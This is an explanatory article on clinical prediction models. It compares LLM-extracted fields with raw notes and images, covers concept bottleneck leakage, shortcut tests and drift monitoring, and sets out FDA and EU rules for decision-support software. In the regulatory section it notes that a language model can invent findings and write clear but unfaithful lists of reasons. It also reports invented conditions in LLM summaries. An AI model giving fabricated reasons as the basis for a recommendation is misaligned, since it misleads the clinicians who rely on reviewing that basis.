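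### Does a prediction from extracted text work better?

In the tests by McInerney and colleagues, models using extracted fields predicted death and readmission about as well as models using the hospital's own billing codes, but worse than models that used the words of the notes directly, either by counting 30,000 different terms or through a fine-tuned neural network. Extracted fields also did worse for classifying chest X-ray reports, even with 105 questions written by a radiologist, but the reports often stated the diagnosis outright, which helped the models that used every word. The fields were extracted by Flan-T5, which is now very old, so the gap may be smaller with a current language model.

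*A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* (Liu, Brown and colleagues, 2026, preprint) compared newer models at two American hospital systems, Weill Cornell and Vanderbilt. The models predicted which patients sent home from the emergency department would return and need admission within nine days. The data covered 100,000 visits at Weill Cornell, of which 1,247 led to such a return, and 10,000 at Vanderbilt, of which 106 did. To avoid leakage, the researchers used only notes written during the visit and left out discharge instructions.

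Their pipeline keeps the extraction step but replaces the simple formula with a second call to the language model. In the first call, the model uses the notes and structured data to summarize how ill the patient is. In the second, it receives the summary and the structured data and answers whether the patient will return, and the software converts the probabilities of "yes" and "no" into a risk. In some versions, the prompt also includes up to three similar past patients who returned and three who didn't.

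| Method | Weill Cornell | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, structured data | 0.691 | 0.799 |
| CatBoost, structured data | 0.723 | 0.720 |
| Language-model pipeline, best version | 0.746 | 0.789 |
| CatBoost, structured data and raw notes | 0.666 | 0.765 |
| CatBoost, structured data and summaries | 0.720 | 0.677 |

The figures are AUROCs, and CatBoost is a form of gradient boosting. The pipeline used Gemini 2.5 Flash at Weill Cornell and GPT-5 mini at Vanderbilt, because the hospitals had approved different models.

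At Weill Cornell, the pipeline with the best of four versions of the Gemini prompt narrowly beat the best conventional model, by 0.023 (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.045). At Vanderbilt, plain logistic regression scored slightly higher than the pipeline, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The conventional models took about a millisecond per patient, while the winning Gemini version took 1.4 seconds and processed about 17,600 tokens.

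Liu and colleagues suggest that Vanderbilt's structured data already captured most of the risk, leaving less for the notes to add, though they acknowledge that they haven't demonstrated this. The logistic regression results fit that explanation, but CatBoost scored almost the same at both hospitals with structured data alone. With only 106 returns at Vanderbilt, and fewer still in the test data for the conventional models, the 0.799 may be partly luck.

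They also argue that the summaries help when a language model reads them but not when a conventional classifier uses them. Their evidence that the summaries help a language model is a rise from 0.703 to 0.746 at Weill Cornell, but both versions included the summary and differed only in the worked examples. To measure what the summaries add, the researchers would have to run the language model without them. The claim about conventional classifiers has some support, since adding the summaries to CatBoost lowered its score slightly at Weill Cornell and more at Vanderbilt. But CatBoost received each summary as an embedding, so this didn't test named fields.

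An automated check also found at least one unsupported clinical fact, usually a condition, in about 24% of Gemini's summaries and about 22% of those by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The check covered only Weill Cornell. It compared each fact with the structured data and a summary of the notes, so it may have flagged some true facts that this summary left out. It couldn't detect a wrong judgement of how ill the patient was. A form that required quotations from the note would expose many of the invented conditions, because no sentence in the note would match them.

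The two kinds of model made different mistakes. Among 231 returning patients in a shared test set at Weill Cornell, both models identified 134, only CatBoost identified 38, only Gemini identified 30, and both missed 29. A hospital might therefore gain more from combining them than from choosing one, but it would also have to deal with false alarms from both.

### What names reveal to the developers

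Named fields can be useful even if they don't improve the AUROC. In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) had an AI system propose yes-or-no questions about emergency notes and combine the five best in a linear model. They wanted to identify brain injury in children who had hit their heads, using records of 400 children with such an injury and 400 without.

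The first model had an AUROC of 0.92, which surprised the team. One of its five questions was whether the child had a brain bleed, which doctors usually learn only from a CT scan. The team found that many children had arrived from other hospitals already diagnosed. Another question was whether the note mentioned a standard coma scale, which reflected how staff wrote notes rather than the child's condition. After the team removed the children with earlier scans and changed the questions, the AUROC was 0.90.

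A raw-input model could have used the same bleeds and the same writing habits without giving anyone a reason to check for them. But the names didn't expose every problem. The third model's questions all seemed medically reasonable, yet its AUROC was 0.93 at one campus and 0.71 at the other. The team found this by testing each campus separately, then raised the lower figure to 0.80 by giving both campuses equal weight in training. Because the team revised the model after seeing each round of results, the final figures may be somewhat too high.

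### The same idea for images

A concept bottleneck model has to predict named findings in an image before it can make a diagnosis. One network, g, gives each finding a score, and a second model, f, uses only those scores:

diagnosis = f(g(x)).

For a chest X-ray, the findings might include fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. A radiologist who disagrees with a finding's score can change it and see the diagnosis update. According to the review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, the main burden is that people normally have to label the findings in every training image as well as the diagnosis.

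Recent estimates of the accuracy lost by extracting features first are fairly small. Wermelinger and colleagues compared 48 named skin findings with the features a foundation model computed from the images, using 20,411 records and nine broad disease groups. The AUROC was 0.856 with the named findings and 0.891 with the image features. The findings came from experts' labels and captions, so the 0.035 gap doesn't include mistakes a network would make in recognising them. On chest images, *DDxBasis* (2026) reports that its bottleneck model was 1.0 to 3.1 points behind the best models, which had the advantage of training on X-rays or sharper images.

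Recognising the findings can be the harder part of diagnosis. In *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026), the network identified 11 findings with an average accuracy of 81%. If the errors were independent, only about 10% of X-rays would have all 11 findings right. A radiologist would then have to correct most X-rays, and making several corrections might take as much work as reading the X-ray unaided.

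### Extra information in the scores

The second model receives only the scores for the named findings, but a score can also contain other information about the image. Suppose a network scores "shadow on the lung" at 0.95 when the image comes from a hospital ward and 0.70 when it comes from an outpatient clinic. A radiologist would read both as "yes". The second model can learn that 0.95 also indicates a ward patient, who is more likely to have pneumonia, so it can still use the hospital shortcut despite the bottleneck. If the radiologist then corrects an outpatient's score from 0.70 to 1, the second model raises the probability of pneumonia as if the patient were on a ward.

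Researchers call this leakage, although it differs from the leakage of a future outcome into a patient's record. With C for the true finding, Ĉ for its score and Y for the diagnosis, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes the condition as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

which means that the score reveals more about the diagnosis than the finding itself does.

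The clearest recent measurement comes from *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026), which used a standard collection of photographs of 200 bird species, labelled by people for features such as beak shape. Classifiers given the human labels for each photograph named the right species only 37.5% of the time, whereas popular concept models score above 70%. Some of the difference is legitimate, because one untrained person labelled each photograph and a network may see a beak more accurately. But when the researchers limited each feature's score to a small patch of the image, the accuracy of a classifier using the scores fell from 72% to 43%, so most of the extra information had come from elsewhere in the picture. Even with this limit, some scores for wings and tails depended on the bird's head.

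The bird percentages can't be assumed to hold in medicine, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject. Rounding each score to yes or no removes much of the room for hidden information, but it also lowered the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.09 in McInerney and colleagues' work. They attribute the loss to discarding the language model's uncertainty. That is plausible, but if the unrounded scores contained hidden information, removing it would also lower the AUROC.

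Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful because no list of findings is complete, and a model restricted to an incomplete list will miss diagnoses it could have made. He proposes training models to stay accurate when a user corrects all the findings, and shows that a model with leakage can be accurate and still benefit from corrections. He accepts that leakage can carry shortcuts, but says every neural network has this problem.

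That reply is a fair defense of the model, but it is less helpful to a hospital that accepted lower accuracy so that its doctors could see what the diagnosis was based on. Adding named findings is a better way to fill gaps in the list. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) does this for a severe lung condition by having a language model extract more findings from the notes. If unnamed information is still needed, developers could pass it through a separate input so that doctors can at least see how much it affects the result.

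### When to extract first

Extraction suits tasks where doctors broadly agree on what matters, the relevant facts are scattered through long notes, and someone will check the fields that decide the result. Predicting risk from a known list of symptoms, illnesses and drugs is a good example. Each field should cover something narrower than the final prediction. McInerney and colleagues warn against asking the language model questions such as whether the patient is at risk of death, because the model then makes the whole prediction itself and the formula that combines the fields only repeats it.

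Raw input is the better choice when nobody can name the sign that indicates a disease. A neural network can detect weak heart pumping from an ECG, for example, but a form for ECG findings has no field for whatever reveals it, so extraction would discard the signal the network relies on. Raw input may also be better for sorting large numbers of cases when nobody has time to check the extracted features, provided that its advantage is confirmed on the hospital's own patients.

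Before building either, a hospital should fit a logistic regression to the structured data it already has. At Vanderbilt, such a regression matched the language model and took less than a minute of computing.

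## How can these failures be tested for, monitored and regulated?

Most of the failures described so far will not show up in a single accuracy score on stored cases, whether a hospital chooses raw input or extracted fields. Testers can find more of them by changing one thing about the input, or about the group of patients scored, and comparing the result with what a sound model would do. For example, the answer should be able to change when the X-ray changes, but should stay the same when only the wording of a note does.

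### A test for each failure

| Possible failure | Test | Sign of trouble | What a pass doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents findings when an image is missing | Remove the image and keep the question | The model names a finding | That it uses the image when there is one |
| Answers from the text alone | Swap in an image that calls for a different answer | The answer stays the same | That it interprets the image correctly |
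| Uses cues outside the organ | Mask the organ | The model still ranks patients better than chance | That it uses signs of disease inside the organ |
| Reacts to tone or habitual wording | Reword the note without changing the facts | The answer changes | That it would question a false fact |
| Carries traces of the hospital | Train a classifier to name the hospital from the embedding | The classifier beats chance | That there is no trace, since another classifier might find one |
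| Ranks hospitals instead of patients | Calculate the AUROC within each hospital | It is well below the pooled AUROC | That there is no shortcut within a hospital, such as the ward |
| Copies the doctor's suspicion | Score only patients with no suspicion on file | The AUROC falls towards 0.5 | That other traces, such as test orders, play no part |

Some of these tests need a baseline, because language models can give different answers to an identical note. If 5 of 100 answers change when a hospital runs the same notes twice, and 9 change when it rewords them, the rewording accounts for only about 4 of the 9.

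A perfect result on a small test can miss a serious failure rate. If a model correctly reports a missing image in all 100 tests, its true failure rate could still be 3%, because a model with that rate would pass all 100 about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In a department where ten images a day fail to upload, a 3% failure rate would mean about two invented reports a week.

### Estimating accuracy at other hospitals

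A developer can run all these tests and still not know how accurate the model will be elsewhere. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to estimate that accuracy from the developer's own data.

One test assumes that reliable signs of disease lie in how the data are arranged, such as the shape of a shadow, the order of the waves on an ECG or the order of words in a sentence. The test shuffles the pixels of each X-ray, the points of each ECG lead, or the words of each note and the letters within each word. No doctor could interpret the result. Shuffling an X-ray or ECG lead preserves only its histogram, a count of how many pixels have each brightness or how many points have each voltage.

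They then train the same kind of network on the shuffled data. If it scores above 0.5, it must have used overall properties such as brightness, which often depend on the scanner and its settings. Subtracting this advantage from the ordinary score gives the estimate:

estimated AUROC elsewhere = AUROC on own test data − AUROC on shuffled data + 0.5.

For chest X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, the estimate is 0.85 − 0.63 + 0.5 = 0.72, or 0.73 using the unrounded figures. The table compares the estimates with the ordinary networks' results on outside data.

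| Training data | Own test | Shuffled | Estimate | Actual result on outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Boston | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 (Stanford), 0.76 (NIH) |
| Chest X-rays, Stanford | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 (Boston), 0.76 (NIH) |
| COVID-19 X-rays, public collection | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans, interstitial lung disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| ECGs, two heart conditions | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
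| Lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Discharge summaries, readmission | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Across all the datasets, covering 207,487 patients, the developers' own test scores were too high by 0.20 on average. Ong Ly and colleagues report that their estimates were within 0.04 on average, but overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out in that figure. Ignoring the direction of the errors gives an average of about 0.05, still far below 0.20. The estimates were more accurate than the developers' scores in 8 of 11 comparisons. They were less accurate for the Stanford X-rays, so the method can be too pessimistic about a network that transfers well.

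The largest error was on ECGs, probably because shuffling them leaves some signs of disease intact. One of the two conditions was hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle that often makes the spikes taller. Shuffling an ECG keeps every voltage, so taller spikes still produce more high values. The network trained on shuffled ECGs may therefore have detected some real disease, which the formula then subtracted as if it were a shortcut. That network also scored 0.60 on shuffled external ECGs, the highest result of this kind in the study.

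On average, networks trained on shuffled data scored only 0.52 on shuffled data from elsewhere, which is good evidence that most of what they had learned was specific to the source of their training data. Some of the individual matches prove little, however. For example, the 0.60 for lung sounds has a 95% confidence interval from 0.38 to 0.81, so almost any estimate would have agreed with it.

Shuffling can also miss a shortcut. A mirrored X-ray contains the same pixels as the original, so the shuffled data wouldn't reveal that one ward stored its images mirrored. Ong Ly and colleagues accept that cues that don't change the histogram need a different test, such as masking the lungs. They also point out that developers could tune the network trained on shuffled images badly and then claim that their data contain no bias. A buyer should therefore ask for the code as well as the estimate.

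Adding a second hospital to the training data didn't solve the problem. The network trained on Boston's X-rays scored 0.73 at Stanford, while one trained on both Boston's and NIH's scored 0.69. The researchers suggest that the network trained on both learned to recognise each image's source and used different shortcuts for each source. Two hospitals may be too few, since a COVID-19 study the researchers cite used data from 20 hospitals and its model did well at independent sites.

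### One outside hospital may share the same cues

Shuffling is a substitute for external validation. External validation can itself miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals, such as chest drains. Suppose a model meant to detect collapsed lungs detects only drains. At the developer's hospital, 80% of patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, as do 2% of other patients. By the formula used earlier for hospitals, the model's AUROC is 0.5 + (0.80 − 0.02)/2 = 0.89. At a second hospital, where the shares are 75% and 2%, it is 0.87.

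The model scores 0.5 among untreated emergency patients, none of whom has a drain. A developer could still truthfully report that its score had fallen by only 0.02 in external validation.

The value of testing a model at a new site depends on how the site's cues differ from those in the training data, not on how far away it is. In the study by Ong Ly and colleagues, the "outside" CT scans came from a Toronto cancer centre that had also supplied training data, so by the strict definition this wasn't external validation. But the scans came from the radiotherapy department, which had its own scanners and protocols, and the AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.66. By contrast, the AUROC of the network trained at Stanford fell by only 0.03 on X-rays from NIH, on the other side of the country. Equipment may not explain the whole drop in Toronto, because the radiotherapy patients all had lung cancer and only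 55 of the 503 scans showed the disease the model was meant to detect.

When choosing test patients, a hospital can list the cues that a model might exploit, such as the make of scanner, the department, earlier treatment and the note template, and look for patients in whom each cue is absent or suggests the wrong diagnosis. A hundred X-rays of collapsed lungs taken before a chest drain was inserted would be a better test of whether the model relies on the drain than 10,000 taken afterwards.

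### Searching a model's internal features

Some shortcuts leave traces in a model's embeddings. Cajas and colleagues built a toolkit with more than 20 methods for detecting such shortcuts. Many of the methods need only the embeddings, the diagnoses and the attribute of interest, so an auditor can use them without access to the rest of the model.

Each method m produces a score sₘ between 0 and 1, and counts as positive if the score exceeds that method's threshold τₘ. The overall risk is the share of methods that are positive:

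R = (number of methods with sₘ > τₘ) / (number of methods).

To check the tool, the researchers generated artificial embeddings and shifted a few of the numbers for one group by a known amount. With a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, 5 of 12 methods were positive. At 0.5, 7 or 8 were positive, and at 0.8 and above, 8 were. Three of the methods are positive even without a signal. Requiring at least 7 positive methods prevented false alarms from these three, but it would also have missed the shift of 0.2.

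That rule would work badly on real X-rays. On the Boston images, only 5 or 6 of the 13 methods gave a positive result for sex, which is below the threshold. But a simple classifier could identify the patient's sex from one of the models' embeddings with an F1 score of 0.99. One accurate classifier is better evidence than a vote among methods, most of which may be unsuited to the signal.

For race, by contrast, simple classifiers found nothing, while other methods were positive. Cajas and colleagues conclude that race is present in a more scattered form, and warn that an audit based only on simple classifiers could wrongly clear a model. The warning is sensible, but their evidence for race is weak, because only 2 of the 10 more reliable methods were positive on the Boston images. A frequency-based method that was often positive on X-rays also gave false alarms on every artificial dataset with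 512 numbers per embedding, and at least one of the X-ray models has 768. The finding could therefore rest on a single method.

Such a search works only for recorded attributes. A model can encode an attribute without relying on it, so the search is best used to choose which cues to test by changing the input.

### Monitoring after the model is in use

A model's accuracy can change after testing, even if the model stays the same, when hospitals replace scanners, update software or redesign note templates. The resulting change in the incoming data is called data drift. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* describes a paper in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acknowledges that tests on past data and fixed benchmarks poorly predict how a device will behave in changing conditions.

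Drift is fairly easy to spot in structured data. Suppose a laboratory switches from reporting urea in millimoles per litre to reporting urea nitrogen in milligrams per decilitre, as American laboratories do. The pneumonia patient's 8.2 becomes 23, and the average for all patients rises 2.8-fold. A program that compares each field's weekly mean with last year's would flag the field within days.

The mean of a single pixel is much less useful, because a pixel has no fixed medical meaning. Simple summaries of the whole image or signal can still catch large changes. Average brightness would have revealed the reversed black and white in Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays, and average voltage would reveal a change of units in an ECG. The voltage check could prevent serious harm, since the results of Nolin-Lapalme and colleagues suggest that the wrong units alone can greatly reduce a network's accuracy.

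A program can track the length of notes and the share that contain each common phrase. If a new template prints "pneumonia risk assessed" in every note, a model that relies on the word "pneumonia" might flag the whole ward. The share of notes with that phrase would jump to 100% on the day of the change.

Subtler changes may appear only in the embeddings. A program can average each of an embedding's 768 numbers over a week and compare the averages with earlier ones. At the usual 5% significance level, about 38 of the 768 comparisons would look significant even if nothing had changed. A stricter level of 0.05/768, or about 0.00007, keeps the weekly chance of any false alarm below 5%, but small changes then take longer to detect.

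Even a real change in the embeddings need not affect the diagnosis. Suppose the model computes the log-odds of disease as w · h + b, where h is the embedding, w the weights and b a constant. If a new scanner shifts every embedding by Δ, the log-odds change by

w · Δ.

Suppose an embedding has just two numbers, with weights of 2 and 0. A scanner that adds 5 to the second number causes a large drift but doesn't change any patient's result. A scanner that adds 0.5 to the first number causes a much smaller drift, but it adds 1 to every patient's log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7 and raises a predicted risk of 10% to 23%.

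The AUROC wouldn't reveal this either, because the ranking stays the same, but the number of alarms would. If the hospital acts on any risk above 20%, it will suddenly have many more patients to check. Hospitals should therefore track the average predicted risk and the share of patients flagged, as well as the inputs. They still have to find out why a figure has changed, since average risk should rise in a bad influenza winter.

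A model can also become less accurate while its inputs and outputs look the same. If a new drug halves deaths from pneumonia, the X-rays and the predictions may not change, but the predicted risks of death will be twice the true ones. A clinic can detect this only from patients' outcomes, which accumulate slowly. Suppose a model's sensitivity falls from 86% to 76%. A clinic needs about 87 patients with the disease, including those the model missed, to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall with an ordinary one-sided test. At ten such patients a month, that takes almost nine months.

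A hospital can keep a few hundred old cases and rerun them after every software update, which is an inexpensive way to see immediately whether the update changed the system's answers. This is particularly useful for language models that a supplier hosts and may alter remotely. The test can't show the effect of a new scanner, because the stored images came from the old one.

### The American rule depends on the input

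In the United States, the regulator's role depends partly on what kind of data a model takes in. Diagnostic software is normally a medical device, which FDA oversees. In 2016, Congress exempted some of the software that supports clinicians' decisions, in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. To qualify, software must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It isn't intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system that acquires signals.
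2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

FDA revised its interpretation of these criteria on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency didn't ask for public comment first, which they consider unusual for changes of this size. The criteria are law and haven't changed, while FDA's interpretation isn't legally binding. The table gives examples from the current version, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

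| Input | Form of the data | How FDA classes it |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray, CT scan or skin photograph | raw | medical image |
| ECG waveform | raw | pattern |
| Recorded cough or spoken sentences | raw | signal or pattern |
| Five successive intervals between heartbeats | hand-extracted | pattern |
| Hourly pulse and oxygen readings in the record | structured | pattern |
| One blood pressure or laboratory result | structured | medical information |
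| Radiologist's written report | raw text | medical information |
| Discharge summary | raw text | medical information |

Software that analyses anything in the first five rows fails the first criterion and remains a device. This rule roughly separates raw from structured data, with exceptions both ways. Software that analyses a series of named, measured intervals is a device even though the data are structured, while software that analyses free text can be exempt even though the text is raw.

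FDA doesn't list admission notes or daily progress notes separately, but its definition of medical information covers the type of information that clinicians would generally communicate in a clinical conversation, which includes most of what they write in notes. A model can therefore qualify for the exemption if it receives the sentence "shadow in the right lower lung", but not if it receives the X-ray itself.

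Transcribing speech may change how FDA classifies it. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public FDA meeting in March, an official said that software that analyses voice characteristics to make mental health recommendations would probably fail the first two criteria, even if a peer-reviewed study had validated it. Neither document gives an example of software that receives only transcribed speech. By the same reasoning as for notes, transcribed speech might count as medical information, even though the transcription software may have added sentences that nobody said.

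### What the exemption requires of a language model

FDA regards software that analyses a patient's record to raise an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device, even if the software uses only medical information. A clinician who has to act at once has no time to review the basis for the alarm. The agency cites automation bias as the reason for this reading.

The 2026 revision is more lenient about software that offers only one answer. FDA holds that a specific diagnosis or directive fails the third criterion, but it now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. According to the officials at the March meeting, this policy can cover a single risk score. One example is a program that predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. FDA would still oversee the same program if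 it predicted an event within the next 24 hours.

FDA also won't enforce the device rules for a program that summarises a radiologist's findings and proposes a diagnosis for the radiologist to review, if the program meets the other conditions. If the program analyses the image as well, FDA still oversees it. In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Carey quotes Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, who thinks FDA has reversed its 2022 position on two of the uses it describes.

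The fourth criterion is the hardest for a language model to meet. Asked about such models at the March meeting, FDA said they may qualify if they sufficiently enable a clinician to review the basis for a recommendation. The agency recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe the training data and validation results in plain language, and tell the clinician about missing or corrupted data. It also wants the clinician to be able to understand how the software applied its logic to the individual patient.

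In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a program uses a patient's record, including the radiologist's report, to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. Although the program does not analyze the mammogram image, FDA classes it as a device because clinicians can't tell which information it took from the record, whether the training and test data were independent, or which variables most influenced the result.

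A language model could appear to meet these demands by writing a clear list of reasons. The tests with missing images showed that a model can invent such reasons, and FDA doesn't specify a test of whether they are faithful. The officials had no specific recommendations when asked what usability evidence would show that clinicians can review the basis independently. The case is much stronger for a model that fills in named fields with quotations from the note and passes them to a published formula, because a clinician can check both steps.

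### What the line leaves out

There is a reasonable argument for treating images and signals more strictly than written notes, because models detect some things in images and signals that clinicians cannot see. Anyone who can read a note can compare it with the model's answer, and the note already records what a person found when examining the patient.

But the type of input is a poor guide to how easily a clinician can check the answer. A summary of a long record takes far longer to check than a fracture on an X-ray. The failures most typical of notes, such as copied suspicions, sensitivity to tone and repeated errors, occur in the software most likely to escape FDA review. The fourth criterion could close part of this gap if the FDA tested whether clinicians can review the basis for the software's recommendations. As long as the FDA relies mainly on labels and descriptions, hospitals that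 buy exempt software will have to run the tests themselves.

Splitting a product in two creates another regulatory gap. FDA generally treats a device's results as medical information when people use them in line with the device's labelling. A network that finds abnormalities in a scan is a device, but a second program that turns those findings into a list of possible diagnoses may not be. If the network passes on its findings as detailed scores rather than plain words, the scores can carry the hospital shortcut into the second program, as happens in concept bottleneck models.

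Regulators have begun to address change over time in software that is still regulated as a device. Michelle Tarver, who heads FDA's device centre, told MedTech Dive that models may drift and become less accurate, which can affect patients. FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* covers a device's whole life. According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a developer could submit a monitoring plan under that draft for how it will detect changes in performance, look for causes such as shifts in the input, and correct them. In a planning list, FDA put the final version on its B-list, the lower tier of its priorities.

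FDA issued final guidance in August 2025 on predetermined change control plans, the National Law Review reports. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes future changes to a model when it first applies. If FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. This makes it easier to retrain a model for a new scanner, but the model a hospital bought may have changed a year later. The stored test cases are also useful for checking these changes.

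### Europe regulates by purpose

European law has no comparable exemption for text. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is normally in class IIa or higher, whatever its input. An independent assessor, called a notified body, must examine it before it can be sold. A language model sold to suggest diagnoses from notes therefore faces the same kind of outside assessment as a network that analyses X-rays.

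The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need this outside assessment. Their providers must control the quality of training data, keep logs, design for human oversight and monitor the system after sale. These duties were due to apply to medical devices in August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency triage of patients, the date is now 2 December 2027. Meanwhile, the EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale.
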